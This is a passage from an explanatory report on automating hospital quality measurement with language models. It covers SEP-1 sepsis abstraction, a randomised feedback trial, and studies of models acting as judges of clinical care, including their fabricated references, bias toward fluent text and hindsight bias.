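The measure is all-or-nothing, so a patient who received every step but one counts the same as a patient who received none. The fluid step requires 2.1 litres for a 70 kg adult. That much can be dangerous for someone with heart failure, so the measure allows a doctor to give less if the record contains an acceptable reason.

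### What abstraction costs and how reliable it is

CMS's instructions turn these rules into a 63-step flowchart. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) describes how the University of California, San Diego, worked through it. Analysts from an outside company, who had no clinical training, made the first determination, nurses on the quality team checked it, and a physician gave the final review. CMS asked for only about 20 cases a month. Five months produced 100 completed abstractions, but 62 fell outside the measure, so the hospitals learned about the treatment of 38 patients.

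Hospitals report many measures besides SEP-1. Boussina and colleagues cite an estimate that one hospital spent more than 100,000 hours and $5 million on quality reporting in 2022. Those hours equal the work of about 50 full-time staff. *Healthcare-associated infections and conditions in the era of digital measurement* gives preliminary figures from a survey of 20 health systems, which each needed the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time employees and spent $3.5 million to $12 million a year.

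People are usually good at finding defined facts in a chart, but SEP-1 is an exception. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of three hospitals in which abstractors agreed on time zero in only 36% of cases. Their kappa for whether the care met the measure was 0.39, about the level that reviewers reach on questions of judgement.

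Problems arise in steps that look factual but require judgment. Suppose a patient already meets the other criteria when a doctor writes "possible pneumonia" at 14:00 and "treating for sepsis" at 15:30, and antibiotics start at 17:15. If an abstractor takes the first note as the suspicion of infection, the antibiotics are 15 minutes late, but if the abstractor uses the second note, they are well within the three-hour limit.

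### A language model inside a flowchart

The San Diego researchers first tested an automated version on the 100 abstractions from 2022. They wrote the flowchart as ordinary computer code, which selects the next question and works out the final result. The code looks up any answer stored in a database, such as the time of a blood test.

When the answer is in the notes, the code splits them into passages of about 1,000 characters and picks the six that best match the question. It sends these and CMS's guidance to a language model, whose answer determines the next step. The model handled 15 of the 31 questions the researchers list. Some were simple, such as whether the patient had come from another hospital. Others required interpretation, such as whether severe sepsis was present, when it began, and whether the notes justified a delay in taking blood cultures.

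The system agreed with the human abstractors on 90 of the 100 cases, with a kappa of 0.82. No single question caused more than three disagreements, but under an all-or-nothing measure, a disagreement on any one question can change the result for the whole case. Five of the ten disagreements concerned whether severe sepsis was present or when it began, which people also disagree about. A physician who examined all ten sided with the system in four and with the abstractors in six. In one of its errors, the model treated palliative radiotherapy, which eases symptoms, as a decision to give comfort care only. Three others came from missing data that no language model could have supplied, such as blood pressure readings taken inside an artery.

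For a later trial, the researchers switched to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024. They ran it three times and took the majority answer. If each run were wrong 10% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. But runs of one model on the same notes tend to share their mistakes. Voting can remove occasional errors, but it can't help when the model consistently misreads a rule. In the pilot, three separate runs of the earlier system gave identical results in all 100 cases, so a vote would not have changed any of them.

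### Facts from the model, rules from code

Trujillo and colleagues, who asked a model for direct verdicts on adrenaline errors in 300 children's ambulance charts, also built SAFE-AI, a system in which the language model only extracts facts. Clinicians first wrote out what counts as an error and which facts each decision depends on. A model then drafted code for these rules, and experts checked the code and locked it. To judge a new chart, the program works backwards from the verdict to find which facts it needs, asks the model for them, and calculates the verdict.

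The recommended dose is 0.01 mg per kg. Twice that or more counts as a mild overdose and ten times or more as a severe one. Suppose that a chart records a child's weight as 12 kg and a single dose of 1.2 mg:

1. The model extracts the weight (12 kg) and the dose (1.2 mg).
2. The code calculates the recommended dose: 0.01 × 12 = 0.12 mg.
3. It divides the dose given by the dose recommended: 1.2 / 0.12 = 10.
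4. Ten meets the threshold, so the code reports a severe overdose.

A paramedic who disputes the finding needs to check only two numbers against the chart. The experts also had to add rounding to the code because computers store decimals inexactly, so a ratio of exactly ten can be calculated as slightly less than ten.

The calculation can be wrong if the model extracts the wrong facts from the chart. Suppose instead that the child received 1 mg, a mild overdose at about eight times the recommended dose. If the chart mentions the dose in both a medication field and the paramedic's narrative, a model might count it twice. The code would correctly divide 2 mg by 0.12 mg but wrongly report a severe overdose. Trujillo and colleagues found six false alarms in which the model had invented doses or added them up wrongly. More often, in 22 of the 300 charts, the system missed an error because it failed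 to extract a fact.

They compared SAFE-AI with the direct verdicts and with a third method, in which the same model answered each step of the decision in order, building on its earlier answers.

| | Direct verdict | Model answers each step | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose: accuracy | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Overdose: share of errors caught | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Overdose: share of flags that were right | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
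| Delay: accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Delay: share of errors caught | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Delay: share of flags that were right | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Breaking the task into steps did not help when the model answered every step. If it got an early step wrong or left it open, it tended to conclude "no error". Fixed code made overdose flags more trustworthy but made almost no difference for delays.

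The figures imply that about 130 of the 300 charts contained an overdose. On that basis, SAFE-AI raised about 27 fewer false alarms than the direct verdict but missed about 14 more overdoses. A hospital choosing charts for a person to read might therefore prefer the direct verdict, which misses fewer overdoses. SAFE-AI is clearly better for recording a finding against a named paramedic, because fewer of its flags are wrong and anyone can trace how it reached them.

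The paper reports inconsistent accuracy figures for SAFE-AI. Its abstract gives 97.9% for overdoses and 91.6% for delays, while its results table gives 85% and 94%. A statistical comparison in the paper also shows SAFE-AI and the step-by-step version being right and wrong on exactly the same charts, which is impossible if one was 85% accurate and the other 72%. The figures in the results table are at least consistent with each other, so 85% is the safer number to use for overdoses.

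SAFE-AI took under a minute to review a chart that took specialists more than ten, but experts have to write and check a new set of rules for every type of error. The approach also works better for adrenaline doses than for sepsis, because a formula can use a child's weight and dose to determine whether the child received too much, but it can't determine whether a doctor's note expresses a suspicion of infection. The model or a person still has to do some of the interpretation in SEP-1.

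### The San Diego trial

Accurate abstraction helps patients little unless someone acts on it, usually through audit and feedback, which means measuring clinicians' work against explicit standards and telling them the results. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether a language model could make this feedback more effective at two San Diego emergency departments between December 2024 and July 2025.

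The researchers randomly assigned 66 senior emergency physicians to two groups of 33. The system checked every sepsis patient's record at discharge. Physicians in the feedback group got a congratulatory email if the care had met SEP-1. If it had not, they got an email that summarised the case, gave the reason and explained how to improve the care or the documentation. The doctor who directs the hospital's sepsis programme sometimes phoned them too. Physicians in the control group got the same kind of feedback only if their patient was in the monthly sample for CMS, and it arrived three or four months later.

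Some physicians left or saw no eligible patients, so 30 in the feedback group and 23 in the control group contributed results.

| | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 180 | 121 |
| Care met SEP-1 | 145 of 175 (82.9%) | 82 of 117 (70.1%) |
| Failed on the fluid step | 3 | 16 |
| Failed on any other step | 27 | 19 |
| Received at least 30 mL/kg of fluid | 54 of 73 (74.0%) | 38 of 57 (66.7%) |
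| Admitted to intensive care | 36 (20.0%) | 25 (20.7%) |
| Died within 30 days | 25 (13.9%) | 13 (10.7%) |

The researchers estimated that feedback raised compliance by 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4), after allowing for the grouping of patients by physician. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly. The trial was much too small to show an effect on deaths, and its results are compatible with a substantial increase or decrease.

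### Better care or better notes

The whole gain came from the fluid step. Apart from that step, failure rates were nearly the same, at 15% of patients in the feedback group and 16% in the control group.

Yet physicians in the feedback group did not clearly give more fluid. In each group, 19 patients who should have had the full volume received less, but only 3 patients in the feedback group failed on this step, compared with 16 in the control group. Some of the under-treated patients may have failed on another step instead, because the published table lists one reason per failure. The most likely explanation for most of the difference is that physicians in the feedback group had learned to write down why they were giving less. Boussina and colleagues accept that this may have happened.

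A recorded reason tells the next doctor that the small dose was deliberate, and having to write one may make a physician reconsider. But the trial gives little reason to think that the rise in compliance from 70% to 83% meant better treatment for patients, although a hospital that saw such a rise would naturally assume it did.

### What the trial can show about the model

The feedback group got feedback on every case, and got it months earlier than the control group, so the trial can't separate the model's effect from the effect of the fast, personal feedback it made possible. Equally fast feedback from a nurse might have worked just as well. Boussina and colleagues cite a review of many trials, which found that audit and feedback increases the desired practice by 6.2 percentage points on average. It works better when performance leaves room for improvement and when individuals get a specific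 plan, and both were true in San Diego. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers would need a third group whose cases people abstracted at the same speed.

That comparison would have been feasible, because the physicians in the trial saw about 400 patients with a sepsis diagnosis in 30 weeks, or about 13 a week. Three experts reviewed every case that counted towards the measure and made the final decision on it, so the trial did not test feedback from an unsupervised model or measure any saving in staff time. The case for automation is stronger in a large health system, where staff could not review every patient by hand. Boussina and colleagues report that San Diego has since replaced its outside contractor with the AI system and human checkers, but they have not published results for that arrangement.

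The experts agreed with the system's verdict in 92% of cases, but three features of the trial inflate this figure or make it hard to interpret. The experts reviewed cases for agreement with the system, so they knew its answer when they formed their own. This made them prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. The researchers also kept improving the system during the trial using the experts' corrections. Finally, 78% of the cases passed, so a program that passed every case would have agreed with the experts 78% of the time. The experts disagreed with the system in 8% of cases, or about 24, which is a lot compared with the 65 cases that failed. A better test would freeze the system and have experts abstract the charts without seeing its output.

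The doctor who phoned physicians was also one of the three experts, so at least one of the people deciding whether care passed knew which physicians were getting feedback. Aaron Boussina, who led both San Diego studies, has a financial interest in this kind of tool. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement of the pilot, discloses that he co-founded and holds equity in Healcisio, a digital health start-up that received part of the funding.

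### Whether meeting SEP-1 saves lives

Patients whose care meets SEP-1 die less often than those whose care does not. This could be because the steps it requires save lives, or because patients who get every step on time are easier to treat.

In a hypothetical case, a 50-year-old arrives with a fever and a cough, and everyone in the emergency department suspects pneumonia within minutes. A 78-year-old with heart failure arrives confused and without a fever, and the doctors spend two hours ruling out a stroke and a heart attack. The older patient is more likely to miss a deadline and more likely to die, even if missing the deadline does no harm.

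Rhee and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. Clinicians read the records of 590 sepsis patients at four US teaching hospitals and noted details that databases rarely capture, such as confusion, a lack of fever symptoms, and other acute illnesses. Care met SEP-1 for 335 of them, and 11.9% of that group died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the other 255. The researchers then adjusted in stages for differences between the patients. An odds ratio below 1 means that patients whose care met SEP-1 had lower odds of dying.

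| Adjusted for | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No patient characteristics | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar factors | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.18 |
| Also the source of infection | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Also the severity of illness | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
| Also the complexity of the case | 1.08 | 0.61 to 1.91 |

The apparent benefit disappeared, but the final interval is wide enough to allow for a large benefit or a large harm. For the 214 patients with septic shock, adjustment barely changed the estimate, from 0.52 to 0.53, although neither figure was statistically significant. Rhee and colleagues therefore think their findings apply mainly to patients without shock. The adjustment may also have hidden some of the harm of late care, because one marker of complexity was needing a procedure such as intubation in the emergency department,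 which can itself result from slow treatment.

The reasons for failure raise further doubt. Only 16.5% of failures were due to late antibiotics, although prompt antibiotics are the part of SEP-1 with the best evidence. The most common reason, at 31%, was not giving the full volume of fluid, which is the most disputed part. According to Nguyen and colleagues, recent trials found similar death rates whether patients were given more or less fluid, although most patients had already received about 30 mL/kg before entering the trials.

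*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, a study of US hospitals, found that 20.3% of patients with suspected sepsis died before SEP-1 was introduced and 20.4% died afterward. Adjusting for the patients' condition did not reveal a benefit. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that meeting SEP-1 improves survival. Several members of the review team, who doubt that compliance saves lives, also worked on the San Diego trial, which showed how to raise compliance.

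### The defenders' replies

The measure's defenders rely mainly on a much larger study, *Effects of Compliance With the Early Management Bundle (SEP-1) on Mortality Changes* (Townsend, Phillips and colleagues, 2021), which matched Medicare patients whose care met SEP-1 with similar patients whose care did not. In an essay for The Hospitalist, the intensive care physician Steven Simpson cites the study's death rates, 22.2% when care met SEP-1 and 26.3% when it did not, and calculates that full compliance would prevent 14,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. 2 Minute Medicine's *SEP-1 sepsis management bundle not associated with improved mortality* reports a larger difference from the same study, 5.7 percentage points.

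A large sample does not remove the problem of the two invented patients. Townsend and colleagues could match patients only on what the databases contained, and Rhee and colleagues point out that Townsend's study did not separate patients with shock from those without it. Simpson's figure for preventable deaths depends on the assumption that the care caused the entire difference.

Simpson also argues that critics demand a kind of evidence that nobody could ethically collect. The usual grading system rates studies of past records as low quality no matter how many of them agree, and researchers cannot randomly assign septic patients to late antibiotics, just as they could not assign people to decades of smoking. This is a good argument for the antibiotic deadline, but it is much weaker for a second lactate test or a fixed volume of fluid, because researchers could test those in trials.

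A commenter on the critical care site PulmCCM, who identifies as a former president of the American College of Chest Physicians, argues that a flat death rate in the before-and-after studies does not show whether the steps work if hospitals were already taking them before SEP-1 or did not take them afterwards. This is a fair objection to most of these studies, but practice did change to some extent. Rhee and colleagues report that lactate testing, broad-spectrum antibiotics and large fluid doses all increased after SEP-1 began, without a fall in deaths.

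In response to complaints about fluid, the same commenter says that 30 mL/kg is not compulsory, because CMS accepts many reasons for giving less if the doctor records one. This answers the charge that SEP-1 forces doctors to harm patients with heart failure. It also means that when two patients receive identical treatment, one case can pass and the other fail depending on whether the doctor recorded a reason.

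The defenders' best argument may be about SEP-1's effect on hospitals. Simpson says many US hospitals had no plan for recognising and treating sepsis before SEP-1, and most now have one. The commenter concedes that a hospital can have quite good results despite poor compliance, but thinks patients deserve a minimum standard everywhere. A measure can help provide that minimum even if passing it in a given case means little.

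The critics, including the Infectious Diseases Society of America and the American College of Emergency Physicians, have not persuaded the authorities. MDedge's *SEP-1 measure saves lives, let's not debate!* reports that the National Quality Forum, which evaluates measures for CMS, endorsed SEP-1 again in 2021 and that its appeals board upheld the decision 5–0. CMS has since added SEP-1 to a programme that, according to the agency's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2026), withholds 2% of hospitals' basic payments and returns the money according to performance. The infectious disease society would prefer CMS to measure death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Simpson asks how low such a rate would have to be to count as good enough.

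Hospitals now have a financial reason to raise compliance whether or not it helps patients. Automated abstraction makes this easier, and improving the notes is often the simplest way to raise a score.

### Judging one doctor by a written standard

The San Diego trial suggests that it would be a mistake to add each doctor's compliance rate to the OPPE data, even though a system that checks every patient makes the rate easy to calculate. The typical physician in the trial had only five or six eligible patients in seven months. If a doctor's care meets SEP-1 80% of the time, there is about a 10% chance that it will fall short for three or more of six patients. In a department of 50 such doctors, about five would fall short for at least half their patients by chance alone.

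The physicians also differed little in compliance. Boussina and colleagues estimated that about 2% of the variation lay between physicians, and the rest between patients of the same physician. With so little variation between physicians, a hospital would need about 127 patients per doctor to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing individuals. At six patients per doctor every seven months, that would take about 12 years. The 2% estimate comes from a small trial and could be far off, but even if the true share were several times higher, a year's data on one doctor would be nearly useless for ranking.

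Responsibility is also hard to assign. At one of the two San Diego hospitals, supervised trainees provide more than 95% of the emergency care, but the system scored and emailed the supervising physician. Doctors who see more confused, complicated patients will also fail more often, for the reasons that Rhee and colleagues describe. Feedback can still be useful, because a physician who reads an email about a particular patient can judge whether the criticism is fair, but a department chair can't judge that from a percentage in a monitoring file.

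SEP-1 also leaves out some of the worst failures of care. CMS selects cases by diagnosis code, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised does not enter the measure. Similarly, the physician who sent home the woman with the aortic tear would have passed a checklist for chest pain, because he ordered the electrocardiogram and the enzyme test and both were normal.

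## Asking a language model to judge the care

In the case of the aortic tear, the committee had to decide whether a reasonable colleague would have ordered a scan, why this physician did not, and what the hospital should change. No written rule settles these questions. A language model can answer them in seconds and sound as confident as an experienced reviewer, but researchers have only begun to measure how good its answers are.

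### How a model is set up as a judge

An "LLM-as-a-judge" is a language model that grades something against stated criteria. Researchers mostly use it to grade text written by other models, because grading by physicians is slow and expensive. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. To judge a doctor's care, a hospital would give the model a record, a rubric and instructions, and the model would return a score with reasons.

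The model can know only what is in the record, so someone has to decide how much of it to supply and where to stop. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), which graded AI answers about cancer patients, the judge saw the clinical evidence available when the decision was due. Supplying the whole record can work badly. In *Peer Review of “Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models”* (2025), Novak noted that models in a study of treatment decisions for severe aortic stenosis did well only when experts had summarised the records and supplied the guidelines. A hospital that prepares such summaries has already done much of the reviewer's work, including deciding which facts matter.

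The rubric divides "was the care acceptable?" into narrower questions with fixed answers. The judge in the cancer study rated one criterion at a time, using categories such as "met", "omission" and "error". Fixed categories make cases comparable and let researchers check the judge's ratings directly against human ones. Three physicians graded 108 of the same answers without seeing the judge's ratings.

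The model's instructions, which cover how to weigh evidence and what to do when in doubt, can greatly change its answers. Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, asked GPT-4 whether patients really had a disease that their records suggested. They added one instruction at a time and compared the answers with those of human reviewers.

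| Instructions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| Also discuss the evidence for and against | 98.0% | 7.3% |
| Also write a clinical narrative | 97.5% | 19.4% |
| Also remember that one recorded diagnosis is not proof | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Also follow rules for handling doubt | 86.8% | 83.9% |
| Also use two worked examples | 82.8% | 73.4% |

Asking for reasons helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the reminder about diagnoses. The researchers added it after noticing that the model kept treating a recorded diagnosis as conclusive, which they could see only because they had cases with known answers. With the same wording, specificity was 83.9% for GPT-4 but 12.9% for Llama 2. A peer review committee might want a similar reminder that a bad outcome does not prove bad care, but it would have to test the reminder on its own cases and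 model.

A reviewer can use the model's written reasons to check the facts it cites. The reasons are less useful for explaining the score, because a model can write a plausible justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

### The nearest tests of a verdict on care

No published study seems to have compared a language model's verdicts with those of a hospital peer review committee or a mortality review. The screening study by Marks and colleagues came close, but it covered only missed diagnoses. Other studies of deaths used models for different purposes. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked models what had killed 118 people. In *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort the themes in coroners' reports.

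The most direct test comes from malpractice law. In *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?*, Bérar, Allain and Bouvet (2026) wrote nine fictional cases of one to two pages and agreed on a verdict for each, consulting a professor of emergency medicine on the one they disagreed on. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral AI whether the care was consistent with established medical knowledge, and submitted each case to each model five times.

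| Case | Panel's verdict | Matching answers (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin given despite a known allergy | Fault | 9 |
| Giant cell arteritis | No fault | 15 |
| Colorectal cancer | No fault | 15 |
| COVID-19, antiviral drug not prescribed | Fault | 0 |
| Pulmonary embolism diagnosed late | Fault | 15 |
| Brain haemorrhage diagnosed late | Fault | 14 |
| Herpes infection of the brain | No fault | 3 |
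| Clozapine prescribed too early | Fault | 0 |
| Compressed nerves in the lower spine | No fault | 15 |

The models matched the panel in 86 of 135 answers (64%). In the 75 answers about cases where the panel had found fault with the care, the models identified that fault only 38 times. They wrongly found fault in 12 of the other 60 answers. These rates are very imprecise because there were only nine cases, and repeated answers about the same case mostly agree.

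All three models recognised that a doctor had been too slow to investigate worsening breathlessness. None noticed that clozapine is licensed for schizophrenia only after other drugs have failed, or that French guidance recommended an antiviral drug for a 77-year-old with COVID-19. In both cases, the care departed from a particular document. The researchers had not told the models that the COVID-19 case took place in France, and the care might have been acceptable in another country. An obvious remedy is to give the models the local guidance that applied at the time, but the study did not try this. It would not have helped with the amoxicillin case, where Gemini overlooked the recorded allergy all five times.

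The panel's verdicts are also open to dispute. Its three members were the researchers themselves, and one of them had written the cases. They decided together, so the study does not show how often they would have disagreed working alone. Bérar and colleagues accept that a real expert might have found fault in the herpes case, as most of the models' answers did.

### Explaining why an error happened

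Root cause analysis looks for the conditions that allowed an error to happen. A team reconstructs the sequence of events, asks "why?" repeatedly until it reaches causes that the hospital can change, and recommends changes. Hospitals receive far more safety reports than their staff can analyse. *Does one size fit all?* (Fong, Adams and colleagues, 2024) uses 47,243 reports from about a year at one American health system, and these covered only seven of the system's 26 event categories.

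An early experiment suggested that a language model could write a passable review of a critical incident report. *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents* (Hölzing, Rumpf and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in December 2023, a trained anaesthetist and ChatGPT-3.5 each reviewed the same 12 reports from a German anaesthesia reporting system. Two experts then graded the 24 reviews without knowing which were ChatGPT's. On the German school scale, where 1 is best and 6 is worst, the human reviews averaged 3.17 for overall quality and ChatGPT's averaged 3.12. One expert mistook six of ChatGPT's 12 reviews for human work and the other mistook five. One of the two was on average 98% confident when making this mistake.

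The experiment was too small to show that the two were equally good. The grades for the machine's reviews had a similar average but varied more, so their quality was less consistent. More importantly, the experts graded language, apparent expertise, logic and overall quality, but did not count how many of the real problems each review had found.

Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, tested four models on 19 published incidents from a US reporting system for radiotherapy. A national panel of experts had already written analyses of these incidents. The researchers gave the models only the background and the account of each incident, and asked for a timeline, a chain of causes, lessons and recommendations. Two medical physicists from a group of five then graded each result without knowing which model had produced it.

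| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published causes that the model found | 80% | 75% | 72% | 69% |
| Model's causes that matched the published analysis | 70% | 70% | 61% | 66% |
| Model's causes that the physicists accepted | 92% | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| Analyses with invented or inaccurate material | 11% | 32% | 29% | 61% |
| Overall rating (of 5) | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

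The physicists accepted many causes that the national panel had not listed. Some were probably real causes that the published analyses had missed. But the physicists could not interview staff or inspect the equipment, so they were judging only whether a cause was plausible. They gave the same score for overall performance only 43% of the time, and in about a fifth of cases they disagreed about whether an analysis contained invented material.

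The task was also easier than a real investigation. The published accounts may contain hints about the causes, and the models may have seen the cases in training. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on two private incidents and found the results satisfactory, but they had no expert analyses to compare the results with. They conclude that people must still lead root cause analysis, because a model cannot examine how staff work or question them.

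One of the 19 cases turned out to be a routine alert with no harm and no workflow failure, but three of the four models still produced causes for it. The fourth gave no analysis. That response failed every measure in the study, though the physicists later recognised it as correct. A model asked for root causes will tend to supply some, which is a serious problem for peer review because many cases contain no error.

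### Missing facts and invented facts

A model can judge only what somebody wrote down, and the chart in the aortic case did not mention the display problem. Nobody has measured how often missing facts produce a wrong verdict on a doctor's care, but they did affect the results of a related test. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a program that checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. The program often marked clinicians' own statements as unsupported because the clinicians knew things the record did not contain.

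The natural remedy is to ask the clinician. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes a private review in which the clinician can challenge the system's interpretation and add bedside observations, the patient's wishes and local constraints. This is still a proposal, and no results show whether a model would weigh these additions properly.

Wang and colleagues measured invented content more directly and found it in 11% to 61% of analyses, depending on the model. They described most of it as minor, unsupported explanatory detail, but did not formally grade its severity. A small invented detail matters more in a review of a named doctor, who may have to disprove it.

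Telling a model not to invent things is a weak safeguard. In *Generative artificial intelligence in forensic medicine* (2026), Ministeri, Esposito and colleagues instructed two versions of ChatGPT to cite only guidelines and indexed medical literature when writing reports on malpractice claims. Of the 123 references the models produced, 24 were fabricated or impossible to verify. Hölzing and colleagues also told their model not to invent anything, but did not count how often it complied.

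Checking each statement against the record works better. When VeriFact did this for hospital summaries, its judgments matched clinicians' on about 93% of sentences. A committee could use a similar check on the factual parts of a verdict. The check would not help with the claim that a reasonable physician would have ordered a scan, because the record cannot confirm or refute that.

### Wording and shifting thresholds

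Ministeri and colleagues gave both versions of ChatGPT the same records from ten real claims but assigned them different roles. They told one to look for departures from good practice and support the patient's claim where this was scientifically plausible. They told the other to emphasise compliance with guidelines and to exclude or reduce liability where the evidence justified it. An expert then scored each report from 1 to 10 for coherence and agreement with human experts' reports.

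In the five claims without liability, the hospital's version scored 8.0 and the patient's 5.4. In the five with liability, the hospital's version scored 3.6 and the patient's 5.2. With so few cases and one grader, these differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that each model's output tended to favor the side it had been assigned. Although a hospital is unlikely to write such openly partisan instructions, "identify potential deviations from good practice" would look natural in a peer review prompt, and it closely resembles what the researchers told the patient's advocate.

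The largest audit of this problem, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), compared how six models and a set of experts judged the quality of German hospital documents. The models scored summaries on five-point scales, chose the better of two discharge summaries, and looked for errors in letters to patients. All six were open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The researchers tried several sets of instructions, then examined what would happen if a well-performing model judge replaced the experts on each task.

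The replacement changed 57.2% of the scores and 41.7% of the winners, and missed 10% of major or critical errors. The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because it includes one-point differences and individual experts also differ from their panel's consensus. But the model usually rated the accuracy of report summaries too highly, and that bias would be dangerous in a reviewer of care.

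More detailed instructions did not reliably help. Adding explicit rules made every model's scores less accurate but helped four of the models find more errors. Worked examples raised one model's detection rate by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 15. Given the same rules, one version of the model Qwen3 caught 90% of serious errors, while a version built for step-by-step reasoning caught 62%. The first version caught more partly because it flagged more, and its overall agreement with the experts was the lowest of any judge on that task.

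The threshold for finding fault can also shift when the set-up stays the same. In the test by Bérar and colleagues, 5 of the 27 sets of five identical requests produced both "fault" and "no fault". One ChatGPT answer about the brain haemorrhage described a delay in ordering a scan but concluded that there had been no fault. The other four answers to the same request called the delay a fault. Whether a doctor is found at fault could therefore depend on which answer the committee reads.

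Voting among several models can even out such variation. Genovese and colleagues describe panels of models that, in general question-answering, matched human judgement better than a single model, but Pakull and colleagues found no clear benefit from a panel. Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, three models judged 44 ethical cases and agreed well with each other (kappa 0.73) but poorly with a panel of physicians (0 to 0.32).

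Calibrating the models to the panel had better results in that study, and agreement rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. A hospital could calibrate a model to its past reviews, although the model would then learn the committee's habits, including its harshness and biases.

Narrow questions with fixed answers are also easier for a model. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant into four predefined categories and agreed with physicians on 93.1% of them. That result is weak evidence of how well a model makes open-ended judgements. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found that reliability varied substantially between tasks, and *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately.

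### A preference for fluent text

When Pakull and colleagues reversed the order of two discharge summaries, the six language models judging them changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. A person had written one summary in each pair and a language model the other, and all six judges switched towards the machine's text more often than towards the person's. Experts preferred the human summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but the judge chosen to replace them did so in only 66.3%. One of the six had written the machine summaries, but others favoured them even more strongly, so the judges were probably responding to a style that language models share. The medical model favoured the machine summaries most.

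Nobody seems to have tested whether this preference for style affects verdicts on doctors. If it does, a physician whose notes are polished, or who uses software to write them, would get a better review than an equally careful colleague who writes in fragments. Showing the model the texts in both orders reveals the effect of position but does not remove the preference for style. A hospital could extract the facts first and have the model judge only those, much as Trujillo and colleagues did for adrenaline doses, but nobody has tested this for open-ended verdicts.

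### Knowing how the case ended

The following case and both verdicts are invented. A 52-year-old man comes to an emergency department with back pain that began three days earlier, after he lifted some boxes. His temperature is 37.6°C, and his strength, reflexes and bladder function are normal. The physician diagnoses a strain, prescribes painkillers and tells him to return if he develops a fever, weakness or trouble passing urine. Six days later he comes back unable to pass urine, and a scan shows an abscess pressing on the nerves in his spine.

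A model that receives the whole record rates the care as below standard because the physician disregarded a raised temperature in a patient with back pain. The hospital then removes everything after the first discharge and runs the model again. This time it rates the care as reasonable because the temperature was barely above normal, the examination found no nerve damage and the advice about returning was specific. The physician's actions were the same in both versions, but the abscess recorded later in the full version made a minor temperature reading look like a missed warning.

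Bérar and colleagues saw a real change of this kind in the herpes case. Mistral AI found fault all five times when given the full story. When the researchers ended the story at the patient's discharge from his first emergency visit, it found none in any of the five attempts, which was also the panel's verdict.

This result comes from one model and one case, and the researchers did not shorten any case in which the panel had found fault. A model that finds less to criticise just because the record is shorter would have given the same answers. To rule this out, a hospital would also need to test cases in which the care was clearly poor from the start. For example, if the man with back pain had arrived with a high fever and a weak leg, the model should still judge the care "below standard" without the later pages.

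Telling the model to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. *ExAnte* (2026) tested whether models could reason as if it were an earlier date and found that they often used later knowledge. That knowledge came from their training, not from a patient's chart, so the result applies only indirectly. Outcomes sway people too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, supervisors of trainee family doctors scored identical decisions about one point lower out of 10 after a bad outcome.

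Hiding the outcome from a model is easier than hiding it from a colleague who has already heard about the case, but removing the later pages may not be enough. A reason for referral such as "returned within 72 hours" can give the outcome away. The person who prepares the file usually knows the diagnosis and may select details that point to it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines this problem in the simulated patients and constructed cases that researchers use to test clinical AI.

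Ending the record at a single point can also hide real failures. If a blood culture turns positive the day after discharge and nobody calls the patient, a record that ends at discharge will not show the mistake. The hospital would need to ask the model about each decision separately, using only what staff knew or could have found out at the time. It could record those verdicts, then give the model the rest of the chart to look for causes and possible improvements.

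## Second reading of medical images

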